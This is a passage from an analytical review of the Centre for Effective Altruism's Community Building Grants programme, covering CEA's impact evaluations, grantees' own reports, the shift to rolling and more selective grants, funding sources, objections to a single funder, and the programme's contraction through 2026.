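CEA gave an anonymous example of each rating. The strong case was a technical researcher at an organisation focused on the long-term future, who had attended more than 20 of their group's events in a year. A group retreat had led to new friends, technical workshops and coaching from 80,000 Hours, and the researcher thought this exposure had made a career in the field more likely. The moderate case was a student planning a master's degree and then a PhD, who would probably have chosen a lower-impact path without the group. The weak case was someone who worked at an organisation close to effective altruism and had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. They thought they would not have considered the job without engaging with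 their group.

Going by these descriptions, the person in the weak case credited the group with at least as much influence over their choice of job as the researcher did. The ratings must therefore also reflect how valuable CEA thought each person's work was. This is reasonable for a funder, but it makes the totals depend heavily on CEA's views about careers, which Michael had objected to.

The review fell short of the evaluation that CEA had promised. The survey covered only ten major grants from 2019, and CEA did not break the ratings down by group or compare the benefits with the cost. Fewer people completed the survey than CEA had expected, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. CEA was also unsure whether its redesigned survey was much better than the old one. Each grant produced about two strong or moderate cases on average, but this figure cannot be compared with the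 2018 target of two positions per organiser, because someone could earn a moderate rating while still a student.

It was also hard to tell how much a grant had improved a group. CEA's main example was Stanford, where the group had grown from a small committee running a discussion group to a 13-person committee with programmes on AI safety, governance and biosecurity. CEA thought the funded organiser was directly responsible for much of this. But experienced members of the movement had also helped, several committed graduate students had joined, and a research initiative on existential risk had started there at about the same time as the grant. CEA also pointed to Brown University, where the organiser counted 37 highly engaged members, up from none a year earlier.

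### Grantees' own reports

A few organisers published accounts of what they did with the money. One of the earliest was Sebastian Schmidt's *EA community building grant* (September 2018). Schmidt and Philip Porter had shared 25 paid hours a week, roughly 0.6 of a full-time job, on top of full-time study and other commitments. Over three months this came to about 325 hours, although the pair were listed in the spreadsheet of first-round grants as one full-time organiser.

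EA Denmark had 44 members, of whom 15 to 20 took part regularly. Because the grant was short, Schmidt and Porter concentrated on helping the group run well after the grant ended. They surveyed members about what the group needed, improved how it introduced newcomers, and set up one team to involve members more and another to work on outreach. They also coached five members on their careers and ran workshops on productivity and learning, which participants rated 4 out of 5 for usefulness to their careers. They tracked their time on the first batch of projects, which took 2.2 times as long as they had predicted.

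To measure results, they sent a questionnaire to the people they thought they had influenced most. One respondent said they had completely changed their plans and now intended to work on reducing the risks from emerging technologies. Another, who was already in a high-impact career, felt more motivated and effective. The group gained perhaps a handful of members. Schmidt thought the questionnaire had "probably" captured some changes caused by the grant, but said it was not yet clear whether the group would keep producing dedicated members.

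The person who changed plans would not have counted in CEA's first-year figure unless they also reached an interview, though a well-considered plan could help a group under the criteria Besceli described in 2019. Schmidt and Porter had dropped a Nordic supplement to 80,000 Hours' advice, the project that most closely matched CEA's interest in careers, because feedback from others convinced them that making the group more engaging and sustainable was more urgent. Schmidt's *Strategy development for EA groups* offers some evidence that this work lasted. It describes three strategy days that the group held between October 2018 and February 2019, which were open to all its members, and Besceli advised on the process.

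EA Toronto reported on a longer period. Its organiser, Colin, worked an estimated 932 hours in 2019, or about 18 hours a week. He spent 130 of those hours (14%) on one-to-one career conversations, including preparation and follow-up, and held about 60 meetings. EA London had given a far smaller share of its time to one-to-one support. Members of the Toronto group had between 40 and 150 further conversations with one another, most of them less formal.

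These figures measure effort more than results, but the organiser was doing the kind of work that CEA hoped a salary would make possible. EA Toronto was also shifting from holding large events and running its own projects to coordinating and supporting other people's work. It expected changes in members' career plans to be its main objective for 2021.

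## What did CEA change after the first rounds, and why?

In October 2019 CEA replaced its fixed application rounds with rolling applications and said it would make fewer new grants. It was also starting to raise most of the programme's money from outside donors. CEA gave six reasons for being more selective. Only one was a lesson about which grants had worked, and most of the others were about limits on its money, staff and leadership.

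### Late payments and too many renewals

The first corrections were administrative. In June 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that it had met its deadlines for grant decisions in all but a few especially complex cases, but had paid some grants later than promised. It planned to:

- move the administration of the grants to its operations team, which already handled EA Grants and payments from EA Funds
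- hire a contractor within that team to help
- leave more spare time in its schedules for cases where it needed further information

In *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix*, CEA admitted that its renewal evaluations and decisions, like its payments, had not always been on schedule. It partly blamed the first round, which it now thought had been too large. Many of those grants came up for renewal in 2019, and assessing them left less time for supporting grantees and developing a strategy. That year, CEA granted $625,067 in renewals, $229,270 to new recipients and $20,625 in "exit grants" to five groups or projects whose funding it was ending.

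Renewals also made work for grantees, who had to survey their members, submit case studies and a membership overview, and write a general report. CEA spent roughly 5 to 15 hours on each evaluation. At that rate, 60 applications in a year would take 300 to 900 hours, or between a tenth and a third of the working time of the programme's 1.7 full-time equivalent staff. CEA did not publish the number of applications, so evaluations may have taken more time than this, but the team probably had other work too. In July 2019 Glass wrote that the team had spent recent months mainly on fundraising.

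### Support for organisers

Besceli had wanted a fairly hands-off relationship with grantees, and in October 2018 CEA still expected them to work largely on their own. It offered regular calls with staff, a private Slack channel, and a September retreat that the Czech Association for Effective Altruism hosted and helped to organise. In summer 2019, CEA invited 16 organisers, nine of them grantees, to spend a week in its Oxford office. Almost all the grantees attended a four-day retreat that October.

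The October retreat had a Net Promoter Score of 83. This score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending an event at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. Of the 23 organisers who answered the survey, 22 planned to change how they ran their group, for example by building a database of members or holding more one-to-one meetings. CEA reported these intentions before it had finished its follow-up survey.

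CEA was also becoming the main source of help for groups without grants. Glass explained in July that LEAN and the Effective Altruism Foundation had moved away from supporting organisers directly. CEA had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff for this work in 2019. It held about 250 conversations with organisers and gave $93,000 to 80 groups for running costs and projects.

CEA acknowledged that some organisers still felt "frustrated and neglected", and a LEAN survey in March 2019 found that only about half of groups knew what CEA offered. CEA had an interim head for most of the year, so the Groups team had no mandate to set a clear strategy and could give organisers only limited strategic advice.

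Some grantees also expected more help than they got. In its 2020 review, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it had not been clear enough about what it could provide. It developed online resources with organisers from Sweden and Norway, and set up fortnightly calls between new grantees and an experienced grantee.

### The new application process

CEA announced the new process on the EA Forum on 7 October 2019. It applied only to new applicants. Anyone thinking of applying could fill in an expression-of-interest form. CEA would then comment on their plans, help them decide whether to apply and agree a timetable with them. It expected the full process to take 8 to 12 weeks.

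CEA now wanted to adapt the process to each application rather than assess everyone in the same way. A group might, for example, focus on a particular kind of project or work in a country where effective altruism was newer. The new process replaced a round that CEA had promised for summer 2019, and CEA later listed that round among the public commitments it had failed to meet.

Applicants who had already spoken to Besceli had done better than the rest. The form could make access fairer by giving people outside his network a way to start that conversation early. However, tailored assessments make applicants harder to compare, because CEA asks them different things. CEA called the changes "somewhat experimental" and said it might return to fixed rounds.

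### Why CEA raised the bar

CEA expected to offer $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants by the end of 2019, enough to pay only one or two full-time organisers for a year. The table groups CEA's six reasons by their basis.

| CEA's reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| The impact of grants varied greatly, so CEA wanted to concentrate on the best opportunities | Lessons about impact |
| A new chief executive might want to change the programme | Leadership |
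| Fundraising had brought in slightly less than expected | Money |
| CEA wanted larger reserves so that it could always fund renewals | Money |
| Staff needed time to support grantees and write policies on salaries and conflicts of interest | Staff time |
| The quality of applications had risen | Applicants |

The first reason matters most for judging the programme, but outsiders could not check it because no comparison of groups was published. When Siebe asked which kinds of grant had the most impact, Besceli agreed that it would be useful to share what CEA had learned but could not say when he would.

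Uncertainty about who would run CEA was a temporary reason, since Max Dalton, the interim head, became permanent executive director that same month. CEA still raised the bar again in 2020 and thought it would probably do so in 2021, so this uncertainty cannot have been the main long-term cause.

Larger reserves would protect organisers who had left other work to take a grant. They would also favour existing grantees, since money held for renewals cannot fund new groups. This added to the risk of entrenchment that Besceli had described at the launch.

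Better applications are a weak reason to spend less. Suppose CEA can afford five grants and scores applicants out of ten. If the fifth-best applicant scores 6 one year and 8 the next, the score needed for a grant rises from 6 to 8, but CEA still makes five grants. If CEA can raise more money, it has a reason to make more than five, because the sixth-best applicant is better too.

CEA recognised that good applications could justify keeping the same bar and spending more, but thought its other reasons for spending less outweighed this. That is reasonable, though it means the decision rested mainly on limits on money and staff. In 2018, by contrast, CEA had responded to strong applicants by spending more.

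### Who paid for the grants

CEA had provided most of the programme's money itself. According to *CEA is fundraising for 2019*, it originally planned a separate campaign for Community Building Grants and EA Grants after reviewing their impact in the first half of 2019. In May it said the review would be late, and that it would raise money that year for Community Building Grants but not for EA Grants. Donors therefore had to decide whether to fund Community Building Grants without the review that CEA had planned to complete first.

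One of those donors was the EA Meta Fund, which was part of CEA's own EA Funds platform but had a separate committee to recommend its grants. According to the EA Meta Fund's *July 2019* (2019), the programme received $120,000, paid in August, out of $466,000 for nine projects. The committee thought community projects were short of money, possibly because it was hard to credit their results to any one organisation. It also thought CEA was best placed to make the subjective judgements about people needed to choose between these projects. It expected the grant to be more valuable for what it taught people than for its direct impact.

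The committee described CEA's early results as positive and planned to examine individual grants more closely if it continued its support. In November the EA Meta Fund gave another $100,000, though it was still looking into ways to assess the additional groups its money would support. It welcomed the higher bar, which it thought could improve the grants and the programme. The two payments together equalled about a quarter of what the programme granted in 2019.

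Open Philanthropy gave much more, but its money also supported CEA's general work. According to its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy recommended $1,755,921 for both purposes in September 2019. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy did not say how much was for each purpose. In 2020 it recommended two more grants for the same purposes, totalling $4,146,795, so it is unclear how much the programme depended on Open Philanthropy.

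Open Philanthropy made these grants to build a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. That goal was narrower than the programme's and could have strengthened Michael's worry that CEA was favouring some causes over others. However, there is no sign that Open Philanthropy told CEA which groups to fund.

### Objections to a single funder

The EA Meta Fund's support for the programme also made CEA more dominant in funding community building. As part of its decision to give the $120,000, the fund passed its most promising community-building applications to CEA. It said it would also refer coworking spaces and other longer-term local projects to CEA, but would still consider one-off projects by local groups. One commenter told the fund that it was unhealthy for CEA to be the only funder in this area. A member of the fund's committee replied that the fund could not offer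 the vetting and direct support needed to fund local groups well.

Siebe feared that other donors would stay away because they assumed CEA had already found all the good opportunities. An earlier forum post had said that private donors may reasonably hesitate to fund an organiser whom several funders have turned down, but that an organiser looking for a salary might have had only one funder to ask.

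Besceli accepted that the programme probably provided the vast majority of funding for people organising particular local groups. He argued that one specialised grantmaker could gain much of the benefit of several by consulting people with different views and contacts. He also invited independent funders to contact him, so that he could advise them and hear about opportunities CEA was missing.

Consultation can improve a decision, but it doesn't give a rejected group another funder to apply to. A few groups had alternatives. The Czech group found private funding before the programme existed, and Harvard's groups drew on the university and well-off alumni. Most groups could not count on a rich university or a willing local donor, so the objection still held.

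Siebe was also surprised that CEA was concentrating on so few opportunities at this early stage, when the movement might learn a lot from trying many approaches. Besceli agreed that exploration mattered but thought making more grants was a poor way to explore, because making fewer would give staff time to try different ways of supporting organisers and different types of project. He also thought community building could do serious harm, but would have favoured a narrower approach even without that risk.

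This makes sense if staff time was the main limit, since CEA learns little from a grant nobody has time to study. But it also meant CEA would choose most of the experiments. More grants would have let organisers try ideas that had not occurred to CEA.

### What happened after 2019

CEA paused new applications on 28 August 2020. It hoped to reopen them around January 2021 but had not done so by March. The programme had still grown, and in 2020 it funded 20 full-time equivalent organisers across 20 groups for $1.32 million, or about $66,000 each, up from roughly $47,000 in the first round.

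In May 2021 CEA limited the programme to 17 universities and 16 cities and countries, and announced that Besceli was stepping down. It chose the cities and countries mainly because they already had many highly engaged members. One commenter argued that these places needed the least help, and that CEA should spend its time on smaller communities in cities like Warsaw and Austin. CEA replied that about half of the large communities still had no paid organiser.

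Groups elsewhere could now apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, formerly the EA Meta Fund. CEA preferred this to hiring more staff because it saw advantages in a more focused programme. The movement now had a second funder for organisers, but this only partly answered the earlier objection. The fund made its own decisions but usually asked CEA for advice, and it accepted only groups that CEA's programme did not cover. Most groups therefore still had one main funder, determined by their location.

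A larger change came in March 2026, when Naomi N (2026) announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that EA Funds would take over evaluating grants. EA Funds had rejoined CEA in 2025, so the work was moving within the organisation. CEA ended its regular check-ins with grantees, who took over the coordination calls and Slack space. It also stopped running the retreat in its existing form, though others were planning a broader event to replace it. Funding continued for 11 existing groups, but the programme remained closed to new ones. In September 2026, the EA Forum still described the move as under way.

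The programme had not grown as CEA imagined in October 2018, when it outlined what local community building might look like within a few years.

| CEA's vision in 2018 | Later figures |
|---|---|
| The equivalent of 50 full-time organisers | The programme funded 20 in 2020 |
| 5 national or regional organisations, each with a handful of staff | 8 of the 11 groups funded in 2026 were national effective altruism groups |
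| 5 people supporting and coordinating grantees | The programme had 1.5 full-time equivalent staff in 2020 |
| More than 100 group members a year entering high-priority positions | In its 2019 review CEA identified 25 promising people whom groups had influenced, about half of them already in relevant roles |

The comparison is rough because the vision covered the whole movement, including organisers paid by others, and CEA offered the 25 cases as an illustration rather than a full count. Still, the programme alone funded far fewer than 50 organisers in 2020, and by 2026 it funded fewer groups than it had in 2020.

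CEA's explanation in 2026 was that the programme did not scale. It wanted to focus on work that could grow by repeating a standard model, as it had with EAGx, a series of locally organised conferences. It had considered writing a similar playbook for groups, but the best groups ran very different programmes and their impact depended heavily on their leaders.

This is consistent with the original case for the grants. In 2018 Besceli also thought that results depended on exceptional organisers, which is why CEA set out to find and pay them. Expanding the programme was difficult because money alone does not produce 50 such people. CEA had some success with open hiring rounds in New York and Cambridge, which produced three full-time organisers in 2020, but the rounds took a lot of staff time, which the programme lacked.

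CEA still thought the groups could have a large positive impact. It believed that most of the programme's value came from the grants themselves, so it could end the other support and keep most of the benefit, but it published no figures for this. One commenter suspected that CEA was undervaluing encouragement and accountability for group leaders because their effects are hard to measure. CEA expected the loss of support to make it somewhat harder to recruit and keep strong organisers, which is a significant drawback if a group's success depends heavily on who leads it.
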